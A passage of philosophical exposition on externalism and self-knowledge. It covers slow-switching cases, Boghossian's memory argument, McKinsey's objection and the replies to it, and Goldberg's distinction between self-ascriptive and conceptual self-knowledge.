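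In *Deference and Self-Knowledge*, Henry Jackman doubts that switches are so common. An American who visits England does not change what she means by "chicory" just by being there. She might if she talked about chicory a great deal with the English and no longer talked about it at home. Two recipes for one brand's product would not produce two concepts either, because people use a brand name for whatever the company makes. A switch would require an unrelated company that happened to use the same name. Externalists also hold that content changes slowly, so moving briefly between groups would not cause a switch.

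Warfield also argued that even if switches were common in the actual world, externalism and armchair self-knowledge might both hold in some other possible world, and so would still be compatible. Ludlow replied that it would be bad enough if actual people lacked such knowledge. He is right that most people want to know whether actual people have it, but the evidence that switches are common is thin. Externalists do, however, have to give up Descartes's view that no fact about the outside world could deprive him of knowledge of his present thoughts. On the relevant-alternatives view, being moved between planets might be enough to do so.

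Jackman uses Burge's arthritis patient to argue that individualists are no better off. They typically say that the patient acquired the public concept only when the doctor corrected him. But the patient would deny that his concept had changed and say he had been wrong about arthritis. If the individualist is right, the patient has misidentified his earlier thought. People accept correction about most of their words, so unnoticed changes of this kind would be very common.

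### The memory argument

Burge had conceded that a traveler who later learned of the switches might be unable to say whether yesterday's thought was about water or twin water. Boghossian found this puzzling, because it means that the traveler knows today what he is thinking today, but will not know it tomorrow. Ludlow put the argument into four steps, given here with Oscar's thought filled in:

1. If Oscar forgets nothing, then whatever he knew before the switch he still knows after it.
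2. Oscar has forgotten nothing.
3. After the switch, Oscar does not know that he was thinking that water is wet.
4. So Oscar did not know it before the switch either.

Boghossian regarded the principle behind the first step as a platitude. The second step is part of the story, since nobody supposes that travelling to Twin Earth damages Oscar's brain. The third step is easiest to see on the replacement reading, which Boghossian adopted for simplicity. On that reading, Oscar can no longer think about water, so he cannot know that he once did. Even if he kept the old concept, he could not make a self-verifying judgement about a past thought.

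Kevin Falvey reports, in a chapter of Nuccetelli's collection *New Essays on Semantic Externalism and Self-Knowledge* (2003), that Boghossian later explained his main point to him in conversation in a way that doesn't depend on claims about memory. He compared basic self-knowledge to the "I am here" of a blindfolded kidnap victim. Even with a perfect memory, the victim can never say afterwards where he was, and the best explanation is that he didn't know at the time.

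### Losing knowledge without forgetting

The first step is less obvious than it seems. Anthony Brueckner pointed out that people can lose knowledge when their circumstances change. A driver who knows that there is a barn nearby may lose that knowledge by entering a county full of painted barn fronts, though her belief is still true and she has forgotten nothing. New evidence can have the same effect. Someone who correctly remembers locking the door may lose confidence, and with it her knowledge, when a usually reliable neighbor says that it was open.

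Falvey gives an example that is closer to slow switching. Sam, an expert on antiques, often walks past a certain shop. Each time, he sees a chair in the window and thinks, correctly, "That's a fine Queen Anne chair". He assumes it is always the same chair, but it is a different one each time, and the chairs look almost exactly alike. Years later he says, "That was a fine Queen Anne chair". He can't now be thinking of any particular chair, because nothing he remembers singles one out. When a chair was in front of him, he could think about it by looking at it. He knew something about that chair and has since lost that knowledge, but he hasn't forgotten any fact about it.

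Falvey thinks the switched traveler loses knowledge in a similar way. While she was thinking about water, her judgement about the thought contained the thought, which was enough for her to know what she was thinking. Now the thought is over and she has confused two liquids. Sam's case also helps answer the comparison with the kidnap victim. His knowledge depended on where he was standing and did not outlast the occasion, but it was ordinary, substantial knowledge about a chair.

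Boghossian's own principle is about someone who remembers everything he once knew. Falvey accepts it but rejects the assumption that anyone who has forgotten nothing remembers everything. Boghossian may stipulate that the traveler is not forgetful, but not that he remembers all that he knew, because whether he can do so after a switch is what is in dispute. Nagasawa (2005), in *Externalism and the memory argument*, likewise holds that the argument uses "forgetting" in two senses.

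Brueckner also suggested that a traveler who cannot recall a thought has forgotten it, which would make the second step false. Kraay prefers to say that forgetting is only one way for memory to fail, since nobody would say that a patient had merely "forgotten" her past after a botched brain operation. Either way, the memory argument does not prove its conclusion, because no single sense of "forget" makes its first two steps both true and safe to assume. On the replies so far, however, a switch can still deprive people of knowledge of their past thoughts.

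### What memory carries across a switch

Ludlow, who set out the argument, also rejected its first step. He held that an externalist should expect the content of a memory to depend on the surroundings in which a person recalls it. On Earth, Oscar could recall thinking that water is wet. Once he has settled on Twin Earth, he instead recalls thinking that twin water is wet. So he no longer knows what he used to know, although he has forgotten nothing. Michael Tye defended a similar view.

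Critics objected that this turns true memories into false ones. Oscar seems to remember a thought about twin water, but at the time he had never had one. Ludlow replied that memory need not reproduce old contents, because its purpose is to provide information about the past that is useful in present conditions. If Oscar learned on Earth that people can drown in water, it is good that he now believes they can drown in twin water. Ludlow later conceded that some of these memories would be literally false, for example Oscar's belief that he once fell into twin water. Kraay accepts that this answers the memory argument but thinks the drawback is too serious, because Oscar could never again remember a thought he had about water on Earth. The drowning example does little to reduce this problem. General facts about water also hold for twin water because the liquids behave alike, but what Oscar thought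 on a certain day is a fact about one event, and a memory that replaces that thought with one about twin water is false even if it is useful.

Burge took the opposite view in 1998 and rejected the third step. He said he had never meant that switching destroys a concept. Concepts are abilities, and people do not usually lose an ability by moving somewhere else and acquiring new ones. On his view memory is preservative, meaning that a memory takes its content from the earlier thought that caused it. Oscar can therefore remember, on Twin Earth, thinking that water is wet. He does not have to identify the content of the old thought, any more than he did when he first had it. He still lacks comparative knowledge, so he could not answer if someone told him about the switches and asked, "Water or twin water?"

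Gibbons supports a similar view with an example. A man has two cousins called Vinnie, one on each side of his family, who look so alike that he thinks they are one person. He remembers seeing one of them dance at his aunt's wedding, and he tells his mother's relatives that Vinnie sure can dance. It seems clear that he means the cousin he saw at the wedding, even though he could not tell the two apart. Gibbons adds that learning of a switch can itself take knowledge away. Before anyone told Oscar about the two liquids, he did not know there was a distinction to draw. To understand the question "water or twin water?", he needs two separate new concepts, neither quite the same as his old one. He then loses access to his old thought only because he has learned of the distinction.

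Falvey doubts that Burge can explain why people have a right to rely on memory in such cases. Burge based that right on the needs of critical reasoning, but nobody has to revise a belief they gave up years ago. Remembering that Bucharest is the capital of Romania is also different from remembering that one had a certain thought on a certain afternoon. Critical reasoning constantly requires people to remember facts and conclusions, but seldom requires them to recall past episodes of thinking, except quite recent ones. Falvey concludes that the right to rely on memory for past thoughts depends partly on living in stable surroundings, which is an empirical matter.

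Kraay observes that Ludlow and Burge both make claims about how memory works without citing any science. Richardson makes the same complaint about the whole debate in *Slow Switching And The Psychology Of Memory*. An article of the same title in *Mind & Language* defends externalism with a theory of what memories of particular events represent. Psychology can show how much of a memory people store and how much they rebuild when they recall it. But psychology alone could hardly decide between Burge and Ludlow. A memory about water and one about twin water would look the same in any experiment on Oscar, so we would still need a theory of content to determine which of them he had.

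### One concept for two liquids

Falvey takes a position between Tye's and Burge's. He imagines a switched traveler called Gloria, who spent a day at the beach on Earth and now says on Twin Earth, "The water was choppy that day". On Tye's view she is talking about twin water, and on Burge's she is talking about water. Falvey thinks her word "water" now expresses a single broader concept that applies to both liquids, much as "jade" applies to two different minerals. He calls what this concept covers "zwater".

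The merged concept fits how Gloria uses the word. She takes it to have one meaning, and, as Heal argued, neither the liquid in front of her nor the one she remembers obviously determines that meaning. Some of her remarks are also based on her experience of both planets. When she says that she always takes her scotch with water, she is generalizing from years of drinking each liquid, so a view like Gibbons's, which traces the remark's content to its causes, cannot single out one liquid. The example of the two Vinnies has the same limit. If the man says that Vinnie is always well dressed, an opinion he formed from meeting both cousins over many years, he does not mean either one.

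On Falvey's account, Gloria's statement about the beach is true, because the water there was also zwater. But if she says "I thought that the water was choppy", she is wrong about her past thought, because it did not involve the merged concept. Her judgements about her present thoughts are still right, because they contain those thoughts. Falvey finds this difference between past and present unsurprising. People often say "I must have been thinking of something else", which is an inference about a past thought, but "I must be thinking of something else" would usually be strange to say.

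Burge allowed that some switched people might acquire a merged concept, but he did not think that such cases were central or that these people would automatically lose the old concept. Both descriptions probably fit some travelers. A merged concept suits opinions that someone has formed from experience with both liquids. It is less convincing for Gloria's vivid memory of one afternoon at the beach, because that memory has a single source and it seems harsh to say that she is mistaken about what she thought.

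### Reasoning across a switch

Oscar's fallacy about the lake of his childhood and the water in his glass illustrates a wider objection, which Boghossian developed in *Externalism and Inference* (1992). People expect to be able to work out, just by thinking, whether a conclusion follows from their premises, even if those premises are false. A switched thinker seems unable to do this.

Kraay discusses an example of Ludlow's in which Oscar falls into some twin water and thinks, "Water is wet". He remembers having the same thought when he fell into water on Earth, and concludes that he has thought that water is wet at least twice. If memory preserves content, he has in fact had two different thoughts, once each. The argument seems good to him, and no amount of reflection would show him its flaw.

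Ludlow used the example against preservative memory, but Oscar is also mistaken on the other accounts. If memory contents shift, both of his premises concern twin water, so the conclusion follows, but the premise about his past is false. The same is true if he has a merged concept. On each account, Oscar's reasoning or memory contains an error that he could correct only by finding out about the switch.

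Burge replied that Oscar wrongly takes the liquid he remembers to be the one in front of him, but does not reason badly. Burge thought Oscar was not to blame, because everyone who reasons has to rely on memory to keep track of what they are reasoning about. Kraay compares Oscar to someone who sees Phosphorus in the morning and Hesperus in the evening and concludes that she has seen two stars, not knowing that both are the planet Venus. Her mistake is about astronomy, not logic. The comparison is imperfect because she has two names and can ask whether they refer to the same thing, while Oscar has one word and nothing to prompt the question.

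Gibbons accepts that a switched thinker will treat facts about one liquid as evidence about the other. If Oscar sees twin water with a purplish glint, he may decide that he was wrong last year to think that water never has one. He then has a false belief about water, but he need not be wrong about what he thought last year, as long as he remembers it and hasn't inferred it from the assumption that he still means the same thing by "water". He can therefore still know what each of his thoughts is. But this doesn't give him a way to check by reflection alone that an argument uses a word in the same sense throughout, and an externalist has to accept that people can sometimes lack one.

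## McKinsey's objection: self-knowledge would prove facts about the world

Boghossian's worry was that externalism would leave people knowing too little about their own thoughts. McKinsey (1991), in *Anti-Individualism and Privileged Access*, argued that if people did know their thoughts from the armchair, externalism would let them know too much about the rest of the world. Oscar, at home on Earth, could reason as follows:

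1. I am thinking that water is wet.
2. If I am thinking that water is wet, then E.
3. So E.

"E" stands for whatever condition in Oscar's surroundings externalism requires for a thought about water, for example that water exists. Compatibilists say that Oscar can know, without investigating his surroundings, that he is thinking that water is wet. The Twin Earth argument doesn't rely on such an investigation either, so it seems he can know in the same way that he couldn't have this thought unless E were true. He could then combine the two and know E without investigating. But people find out whether a liquid exists by looking for it or by asking someone who has, and it is hard to see how introspection could show that water exists.

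McKinsey agreed with Burge that people can know something without first knowing everything it depends on. His objection was that once Oscar knows his thought, he can deduce that there is water, even if he did not need to check for water first. Appealing to basic self-knowledge therefore does not answer the objection, since being more certain of what he is thinking should make Oscar more certain of what follows from it.

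### What a thought about water requires

Whether the objection succeeds depends partly on what externalists mean when they say that a thought depends on water. Saul Kripke held, as many philosophers do, that nobody could have had different parents. On this view, Oscar could not have thought anything if his mother had never existed. Yet he cannot deduce from the armchair that she existed. Burge could say that thoughts about water depend on water in the same way. McKinsey replied that this would make externalism trivial, since every thought Oscar has depends on his mother. He concluded that externalists must mean the stronger claim that one can deduce E from the fact that Oscar is thinking about water, using only truths that people can know from the armchair.

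According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Anthony Brueckner answers that a thought about water depends on water because of its content. This seems right, because Oscar could have none of his thoughts without his mother, whereas replacing the water around him would change only some of them. Externalists can find this dependence interesting without holding that anyone could deduce it a priori.

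It is also unclear what E is, since Burge allowed that a person might acquire the concept of water just by working out a theory of it. Boghossian (1997), in *What the Externalist Can Know a Priori*, therefore considered a thinker, Oscar, who has no views about chemistry and so cannot have acquired the concept by theorizing. The concept's role in his thinking cannot explain why he has it either, because Twin Oscar's concept plays the same role. Oscar must then have acquired it through contact with water or with other speakers who have the concept, so he can conclude that water or such speakers exist. Burge himself had found it incredible that someone so ignorant of chemistry could have beliefs about water if neither existed. This conclusion is weaker than "water exists", but it would still let Oscar rule out, by introspection, that he was alone in a universe without water. Brown (1995), in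 *The Incompatibility of Anti-Individualism & Privileged Access*, had already given a similar argument.

Brian McLaughlin and Michael Tye doubted that the list of ways to acquire the concept was complete. Brown had tried to rule out other ways with the example of a solitary thinker who has a concept of sofas but no opinion on whether it covers broad, overstuffed armchairs. She argued that without a community to settle the question, the concept would have no definite application. McLaughlin and Tye replied that it would be vague but still a concept. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Brown then limited her argument to concepts that are not vague, but later conceded that thinkers could not tell by reflection alone whether her argument applied to them.

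### A planet with no water

Even if thinking about water does require water, Oscar may need evidence to know that it does. Putnam told his story knowing that the liquid on Earth was H2O. If chemists had found that "water" named no single kind of stuff, we might have learned nothing about the word from his story. Boghossian tested this idea with Dry Earth, a planet that seems to its inhabitants exactly as Earth seems to us. They seem to see rivers and drink a clear liquid from the tap, but the liquid is an illusion. What is Dry Oscar, Oscar's counterpart there, thinking when he says "water is wet"?

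One answer is that he is not thinking anything and only seems to himself to be. As the introduction to Wright, Smith and Macdonald (2000), *Knowing Our Own Minds*, points out, such a delusion is hard to reconcile with first-person authority. Another answer is that his concept is made up of descriptions, such as "clear, tasteless liquid that fills the lakes", which nothing around him satisfies. But most externalists think that Oscar's concept of water is not made up of other concepts. The two men's concepts would then differ in structure as well as content, even though the men are the same inside. That is a problem because the structure of a concept seems to be entirely in the head. Ludlow was willing to say that even structure depends on the surroundings, though he admitted that the view was uncomfortable.

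Korman (2006), in *What Externalists Should Say About Dry Earth*, replies that externalism is a claim about natural kinds and doesn't cover words that turn out not to name one. He thinks speakers implicitly accept several conditional rules for "water". If the samples around them share a composition, the word applies to whatever has that composition. If the samples vary widely, it applies to anything that looks and behaves like water. If there are no samples, it applies to whatever has the features that people believed water to have. Korman imagines that the illusion on such a planet fades and, years later, a liquid with all these features starts to fall as rain. The inhabitants would surely say they had real water for the first time.

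On this account Dry Oscar has a concept, and people can learn by reflection what the rules are but not which of them applies. Oscar therefore cannot know from the armchair that his thought requires water. Larkin, in *Twin Earth, Dry Earth, and Knowing the Width of Water*, also argues that the Twin Earth story relies on empirical assumptions. This is the most promising reply to Boghossian's version because it explains why the story seems to be pure armchair reasoning. People already have the chemistry of water in mind when they tell it.

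McKinsey (2002), in *Forms of Externalism and Privileged Access*, denied that this reply worked against his own version. He needed only the principle that if people can know something from the armchair, they can also know from the armchair whatever it logically implies. Oscar therefore did not have to know from the armchair that thinking about water requires E. In McKinsey's clearest example, Dave, a new graduate student, sees Larry, the department chair, sweeping the seminar room in old clothes and takes him for a janitor. "Dave thinks that Larry is a janitor" relates Dave to Larry, and it can be true only if Larry exists. So Dave cannot know from the armchair that he has this thought about Larry, because he could then also know from the armchair that Larry exists, which he cannot.

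McKinsey concluded that people do not always have armchair knowledge of the content of their thoughts, whatever the truth about words like "water". He still held that they can know from the armchair whatever makes a thought the thought it is, which he took to be always internal. The example of Larry is persuasive, but it settles less about water. A thought about Larry logically implies that Larry exists, while Brueckner and Korman both deny that a thought about water implies in the same way that water exists.

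### Warrant that does not reach the conclusion

Martin Davies and Crispin Wright granted both premises for the sake of argument but denied that Oscar could use them to learn the conclusion. Their reply concerns warrant, whatever gives a person the right to hold a belief. Wright's *Some Reflections on the Acquisition of Warrant by Inference* (2003) illustrates the reply with an example of Fred Dretske's.

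A visitor to a zoo sees some striped animals and believes, with good reason, that they are zebras. If they are zebras, they are not cleverly disguised mules. The visitor could deduce this, but it would be absurd for her to claim that she had found out by deduction that there was no trick. Her only evidence is how the animals look, and disguised mules would look the same. Their look supports her belief that they are zebras only if she is already entitled to assume that nobody has disguised any mules. So she is entitled to believe the conclusion, but that entitlement does not come from the argument. Wright says that in such cases warrant fails to transmit.

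He thought that Oscar was in a similar position. On the strong form of externalism that McKinsey's argument assumes, someone on Dry Earth would not have the thought that water is wet, but it would seem to him that he did. Oscar can trust his judgement about his thought only if he is already entitled to assume that he is not under this illusion, so he cannot use the judgement to rule the illusion out. Davies argued similarly that if Oscar doubted that there was water, he would also have to doubt that there was any such thought for him to know about.

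Wright then noticed a difficulty with his diagnosis. If Oscar had grown up with XYZ, he would have had a different thought, not the illusion of one. The absence of water therefore does not by itself undermine his judgement, though the absence of any watery liquid would. So Wright revised his diagnosis to say that Oscar's warrant covers the conclusion that his community has encountered water, but not the further conclusion that it has encountered some watery liquid or other. Oscar has to take that further conclusion for granted from the start, and once he does, he learns from the argument only that the liquid is water. Wright found that harmless, because "water" is the word for whatever watery liquid people have in fact encountered. Similarly, people need no evidence that they are here rather than over there, provided they are somewhere.

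But if experience entitles Oscar to assume that he is not on Dry Earth, then his knowledge of his own thoughts rests on experience after all. Wright answers that Oscar needs no evidence for the assumption. He has a default entitlement to take it for granted that his concepts are in order until he has reason to doubt it. People rely on their senses in the same way. They can check their eyesight, but only by trusting another perception that they have not checked.

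Several critics, including Brown and Brueckner, objected that this gives McKinsey what he wanted. They thought it absurd that Oscar should have any warrant for the conclusion without evidence, however he reached it. McKinsey (2003), in *Transmission of Warrant and Closure of Apriority*, added that if Oscar's warrant for his judgement depends on a warrant for E, he can have armchair warrant for the judgement only if he has it for E. He also denied that anyone has the right to assume such a thing without evidence. Oscar has ample evidence that there is water, since he has drunk it and washed in it every day, and a person with no evidence would not be entitled to assume it. Pritchard, in *McKinsey paradoxes, radical scepticism, and the transmission of knowledge across known entailments*, likewise argues that Davies and Wright do not meet McKinsey's challenge. Davies can avoid part of the objection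 by taking no position on whether Oscar has armchair warrant for E.

Wright replied that it would be absurd only if Oscar could earn a warrant for the conclusion by reflection. A default entitlement is different, since jurors who presume that a defendant is innocent have not discovered anything about him. One drawback of this reply, which Wright accepted, is that Oscar would have to withdraw his claim about what he was thinking if he learned that he had been living on Dry Earth. Wright (2000), in *Replies*, called his diagnosis "worst-case" because it allows that people can know a sufficiently strong externalist premise without empirical evidence, which he thought uncertain. Externalists who accept Korman's account of Dry Earth do not have to allow this, so they do not need the default entitlement.

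### Giving something up

Some philosophers respond to McKinsey's argument by giving up the claim that we can know the content of our thoughts by reflection alone. Nuccetelli, in *Knowing that One Knows What One Is Talking About*, points to the physicists who believed in a "luminiferous ether", a medium that was supposed to fill empty space and transmit radiation. They gave up the term after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887, and before then they could not have learned by reflection that it named nothing. Nuccetelli concludes that externalists should treat knowledge of content as empirical. Her example seems to support only the weaker conclusion that the physicists needed an experiment to learn whether their word named anything. They could still know without one that they were thinking about the ether and not about magnetism.

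Bill Brewer gave a different reason. He held that people have the concept of water only if they can pick out water by perception, so anyone who can think about water already knows that it exists. Boghossian and Peacocke replied that people may need experience to acquire a concept but not to use it afterwards. For instance, children learn number words from other people and can then do sums in their heads. Mark Rowlands conceded less, holding that Oscar can still know without empirical investigation that if E is true, he is thinking that water is wet.

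Another response is to accept the conclusion. Sawyer (1998), in *Privileged Access to the World*, defended externalism by arguing that people do have armchair knowledge of the external world. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, she meant only a weak warrant that new evidence could easily overturn, and did not claim to have refuted skeptics about the external world. Her position is therefore close to Wright's.

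### Starting from an intention

McKinsey named intention, along with belief and desire, as an attitude that people supposedly know about from the armchair. His argument works just as well when Oscar gets up for a drink:

1. I intend to drink water.
2. If I intend to drink water, then E.
3. So E.

Condition E is the same as before, because the intention involves the same concept of water. E concerns how the person came to be able to think about water at all, and does not require any water in the tap. Someone lost in a desert can intend to drink water and never find any.

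Oscar may be wrong that he intends to drink water, but the argument would still work. If he only wishes for water, or is wondering whether to have some, he is still thinking about water, and E still follows. A better explanation of how people know that they intend something would therefore not solve the problem.

Boghossian relied on knowledge of an intention even in the original version. His thinker must know that he intends "water" to name a natural kind, and Boghossian said that believers in armchair self-knowledge have to accept that people know this without investigation. If people could not know their intentions from the armchair, his argument about belief would also be weaker.

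Dry Earth looks odder when we ask what someone is trying to do. If Dry Oscar has no concept where Oscar has the concept of water, he does not intend to drink water or anything like it. He walks to the sink, turns on the tap and lifts the glass, yet nothing could count as success. Korman's account is more believable here. It implies that Dry Oscar is trying, and always failing, to drink a clear, tasteless liquid, which at least explains why he went to the sink.

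The argument from names is harder to resist. If Dave intends to telephone Larry, Larry exists, and Dave cannot know that by reflection alone. Wright could answer that Dave is entitled to take Larry's existence for granted while he makes his plans. But if Larry turned out to be a hoax, Dave would have to admit that he had been wrong about what he intended, not just that his plan had failed.

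## Goldberg's view: two senses of knowing one's own thought

Sanford Goldberg (2003), in *What Do You Know When You Know Your Own Thoughts?*, a chapter of Nuccetelli's MIT Press collection, holds that at least one argument for incompatibilism is sound and that externalists can accept it. Most philosophers in this debate assume that such an argument would count heavily against externalism. Goldberg thinks that "knowing one's own thought" covers two kinds of knowledge. On his view, externalism is compatible with what Burge calls basic self-knowledge, but someone who has this knowledge may still not know her thought in the other sense.

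Goldberg wanted an argument that would work even if he granted everything Burge had said about self-verifying judgements, and Boghossian's memory argument did not give him one. Boghossian relied on the fact that a switched traveler can no longer make a self-verifying judgement about yesterday's thought. But the traveler could make one yesterday, and if such judgements always amount to knowledge, he knew then what he was thinking. A compatibilist can then insist that one of the assumptions about memory must be false without saying which. Goldberg instead described someone who fails to know a thought while she is still having it. Boghossian told Goldberg in conversation that he does not endorse this version of the argument.

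### Learning of a switch in mid-thought

Suppose a woman is thinking "I am thinking that water is wet" when someone truthfully tells her that she was once the victim of slow switching. She does not learn which planet she is on now, or how long she has spent on either. She goes on thinking, in the same words, that she is thinking that water is wet. According to Goldberg, she has the same thought before and after the news and can still make the self-verifying judgement about it, but after hearing the news she does not count as knowing the thought.

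A compatibilist might object that the news changes the thought. On this view, "water" now expresses a different concept because it plays a different part in her reasoning, since she has begun to wonder which liquid it applies to. Gibbons had suggested something similar. Goldberg replies that nothing seems to prevent her from intending to use "water" in one sense throughout those few seconds. If she carries out the intention, she has only one thought. He argues that anyone who denies she can carry it out would have to accept the replacement reading of switching, on which acquiring a new concept destroys the old one. He finds that reading implausible even over several years, and more so over a few seconds.

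The reply does not fully address Gibbons's position, because he traced the change to what the traveler has learned rather than to where she has lived, and so did not need the replacement reading. But Goldberg seems right about the case. A jeweler who hears mid-sentence that "jade" covers two minerals can finish the sentence and mean by the word what she meant when she began it.

A compatibilist could instead agree that the thought stays the same and say that her knowledge of it does too, since she can still judge truly that she is thinking it. Anthony Brueckner argued this in 2000. Goldberg accepts that she keeps her basic self-knowledge and could not lose it, so he needs to show that she lacks something else that deserves to be called knowledge of her thought.

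### Two arguments she cannot choose between

Goldberg now supposes that the traveler also receives full explications of the concept that people on Earth express with "water" and the concept that people on Twin Earth express with it. He leaves the explications schematic, but the chemical formulas can illustrate them. The traveler considers two arguments in her own language while making the judgement in their first line.

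The H2O argument:

1. I am thinking that water is wet.
2. Water is H2O.
3. So there is a liquid, H2O, of which I have at least once thought that it is wet.

The XYZ argument:

1. I am thinking that water is wet.
2. Water is XYZ.
3. So there is a liquid, XYZ, of which I have at least once thought that it is wet.

An argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, and sound if it is valid and its premises are true. The traveler knows that at most one of these arguments is sound, but she cannot work out which by reflecting on her thought. She can guarantee that an argument is valid or that its second premise is true, but not both at once. If she decides to use "water" in one sense throughout, both arguments are valid, but she cannot tell whether "Water is H2O" is true as she is using the word. If she instead lets "water" in the second line mean whatever makes that line true, she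 cannot tell whether the word has changed its meaning since the first line.

Her decision to use "water" in one sense partly answers Boghossian's objection that externalism would leave people unable to tell whether their own reasoning is valid. This answer works for premises that a person considers together, but it works less well when one of Oscar's premises is a memory from Earth. If he decides that "water" has one sense throughout, his argument becomes valid, but one premise becomes false.

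Goldberg wanted second premises that, if true, are true because of the concept alone, which makes it strange that the traveler cannot find out by reflection which one is true. The chemical formulas obscure this feature of the example, since nobody knows by reflection alone that water is H2O. Most externalists also doubt that any description captures the concept of water so completely. The test does not require premises of this kind, however. The traveler may know all of chemistry, as well as which liquid each planet's inhabitants call "water", and still be unable to choose between the arguments.

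### Is this a new kind of ignorance?

Compatibilists already had two ways to describe what a switched person does not know while granting that she knows her thought. Falvey and Owens would say that she lacks comparative knowledge, and Burge would say that she cannot explicate her concept. Goldberg argues that neither description fits the traveler.

He responds to the suggestion that she lacks comparative knowledge by pointing out that she arguably can say whether she was thinking about water or about twin water. She can say "I'm thinking a water thought", meaning by "water" what she meant a moment ago, and she will be right. This is not very convincing. Her answer is true, but she would have used the same words if she had been thinking about twin water, so it does not show that she can tell the two apart. Now that she has both explications, she can also think about each liquid under its chemical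 name. If someone asks whether her original thought has the same content as the one she would express with "The liquid that people on Earth call 'water' is wet", she does not know, which looks very much like a failure to compare two thoughts.

His argument about explication is stronger. Burge introduced the distinction for people like the arthritis patient, who only partially understands his concept. The traveler can explicate both concepts completely, but she cannot connect either explication with the thought she is having. A better explication would not help her. Burge could still say that she is unable to explicate the concept she is using, even though she could explicate it under another label, such as "the concept people express with 'water' on Earth". But this would stretch the distinction to cover a person who does not misunderstand anything.

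The effect of her ignorance matters more than whether we call it comparative or give it a new name. She knows what falls under each concept, but cannot use that knowledge when she reasons with "water". Goldberg challenged anyone who thinks she does know her thought to explain her position in another way. The comparative explanation is probably the best available, but it does not make her ignorance harmless.

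### Ascribing a thought and knowing its concepts

In Goldberg's terms, a person has self-ascriptive knowledge of a thought if she knows that she is thinking it, as she does whenever she has basic self-knowledge. She has conceptual self-knowledge ("C-self-knowledge") if she knows the thought in the way needed to tell which of the two arguments is sound. He concludes that, if externalism is true, a person can have self-ascriptive knowledge of a thought without conceptual self-knowledge of it. No argument of this kind could show that she would lack basic self-knowledge if externalism were true.

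Self-ascriptive knowledge is rather thin, but Goldberg does not think it is empty. A person who has it must be able to use the verb "think" about herself in the present tense and must possess the concepts in her thought. Someone who said "Dogs are friendly" but did not know that dogs are animals would probably not have the concept of a dog. Possessing a concept therefore requires being able to apply some of what one knows about it. The traveler can do that much, since she knows that water is a liquid, that people drink it and that it puts out fires.

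People in 1750 could not have chosen between the H2O and XYZ arguments either, and it would be absurd to say that they did not know what they were thinking. Goldberg can avoid saying this because he counts a person as failing to know her thought only when she already has the explications she needs. But this restriction shows how unusual the missing knowledge is. A modern chemist who has never left Earth can pick out the sound argument, but she relies on what she and others have discovered about the liquid around them. So if externalism is true, people who have conceptual self-knowledge of their thoughts about water usually have it partly from experience.

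Goldberg supports his distinction with the logician Jaakko Hintikka's work on knowledge. Hintikka observed that the standards for knowing that something is so do not determine what counts as knowing who, what, when or where, and that the latter standards vary with the purpose of the conversation. The philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser suggested to Goldberg that, similarly, one can know that one is thinking something without knowing what one is thinking in thinking it. Parent later built his own account on a similar contrast.

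Goldberg also speculated that the contrast might answer McKinsey. McKinsey's argument may seem to give people knowledge of the world only because it confuses knowing that one is thinking something with knowing what one is thinking. This reply looks unpromising, because McKinsey's first premise is just that Oscar is thinking that water is wet, and Oscar knows exactly that if he has self-ascriptive knowledge. If that premise and the externalist premise imply that there is water, they do so whether or not Oscar could choose between the H2O and XYZ arguments.

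Another response is to accept the case but deny that it involves two kinds of knowledge. Bradley (2014), in *A Relevant Alternatives Solution to the Bootstrapping and Self-Knowledge Problems*, lists Goldberg's chapter among approaches similar to his own. On his version of the relevant-alternatives view, eliminating the alternatives relevant to one inquiry may not be enough for knowledge when new ones become relevant. For example, a man knows that he has hands because he can eliminate the possibility that he has hooks, even if he cannot eliminate the possibility that he is a brain in a vat with simulated hands. Similarly, one could say that the traveler knew she was thinking about water as long as the alternative was something like gin, but that the news has added an alternative she cannot eliminate.

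This is simpler than Goldberg's account, and it explains why hearing the news makes a difference. But it suggests that she no longer knows she is thinking that water is wet, which is hard to accept because her judgement would have been true whichever liquid she was thinking about. Goldberg's distinction allows that she does know this, even though she cannot say which liquid her thought is about.

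### The exchange with Brueckner

Goldberg had already developed the case of the informed traveler in a series of short papers in *Analysis* between 1997 and 2000. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his argument in those papers rests on the principle that someone does not know the content of what she says or believes if she recognizes more than one relevant interpretation of it and has nothing to decide between them.

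In 1999, Brueckner objected that a person in this position lacks only comparative knowledge, which most compatibilists were already willing to give up. Goldberg answered that his principle applies only when the rival interpretation is relevant and the person knows that it is. In such cases, even philosophers who think that people can usually ignore twin water would require her to rule it out. In 2000, Brueckner replied that she can still make a self-verifying judgement about her thought, and so still knows it. Goldberg responded with another paper, on semantic intentions. He also accepted that his argument does not show that externalism and armchair self-knowledge are incompatible in general, since few people have been told that they were switched.

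Brueckner and Goldberg both have a point. Suppose a man gets the message "Meet me at the Red Lion", and then learns that the town has two pubs of that name. He tells a friend, "She wants to meet us at the Red Lion." He knows this because she wrote it, but if the friend asks whether he knows where she wants to meet them, he has to say no. Brueckner's defence of the traveler's knowledge resembles the man's first claim, and Goldberg's principle resembles his answer to the friend. The principle is plausible if "knowing the content" means being able to say which of the recognized interpretations is correct. It is false if the phrase means only knowing that one has the thought, because self-verifying judgements are counterexamples.

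Others have doubted whether any principle could support the arguments from switching. Morvarid (2015), in *The Epistemological Bases of the Slow Switching Argument*, examined two proposed principles, found neither plausible, and concluded that the slow-switching argument fails at the outset.

Gary Ebbs raised a different objection, that such arguments undermine themselves. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone who doubts whether she knows her own thoughts has to say something like "If I am on Earth, then my words 'water is wet' express the thought that water is wet." But this sentence uses the word "water". If she does not know which thought she expresses with that word, she does not know what the whole sentence means, so she can hardly be justified in accepting it.

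Brueckner answered that the sentence is true whichever planet's language she speaks, so she can accept it without knowing which thought it expresses. Ebbs replied that the sentence is false in a world where H2O fills the lakes and "water" refers to it, but "Earth" names the other planet. Brueckner then argued that either her words express what she takes them to express, and his argument stands, or they do not, and she is wrong about her own thoughts anyway. The two continued the debate in *Debating Self-Knowledge* (2012), where a version of Ebbs's worry remains.

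The objection has less force against Goldberg's traveler than against a general skeptic. She has actually been switched, and she can describe her situation without using the doubtful word, by asking whether the liquid she calls "water" is H2O or XYZ. She has to assume that "hydrogen" and "oxygen" mean the same on both planets. Goldberg's distinction also gives her a way to accept sentences that contain "water", since she can know that she accepts such a sentence without knowing which liquid it is about.

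### The recollection problem

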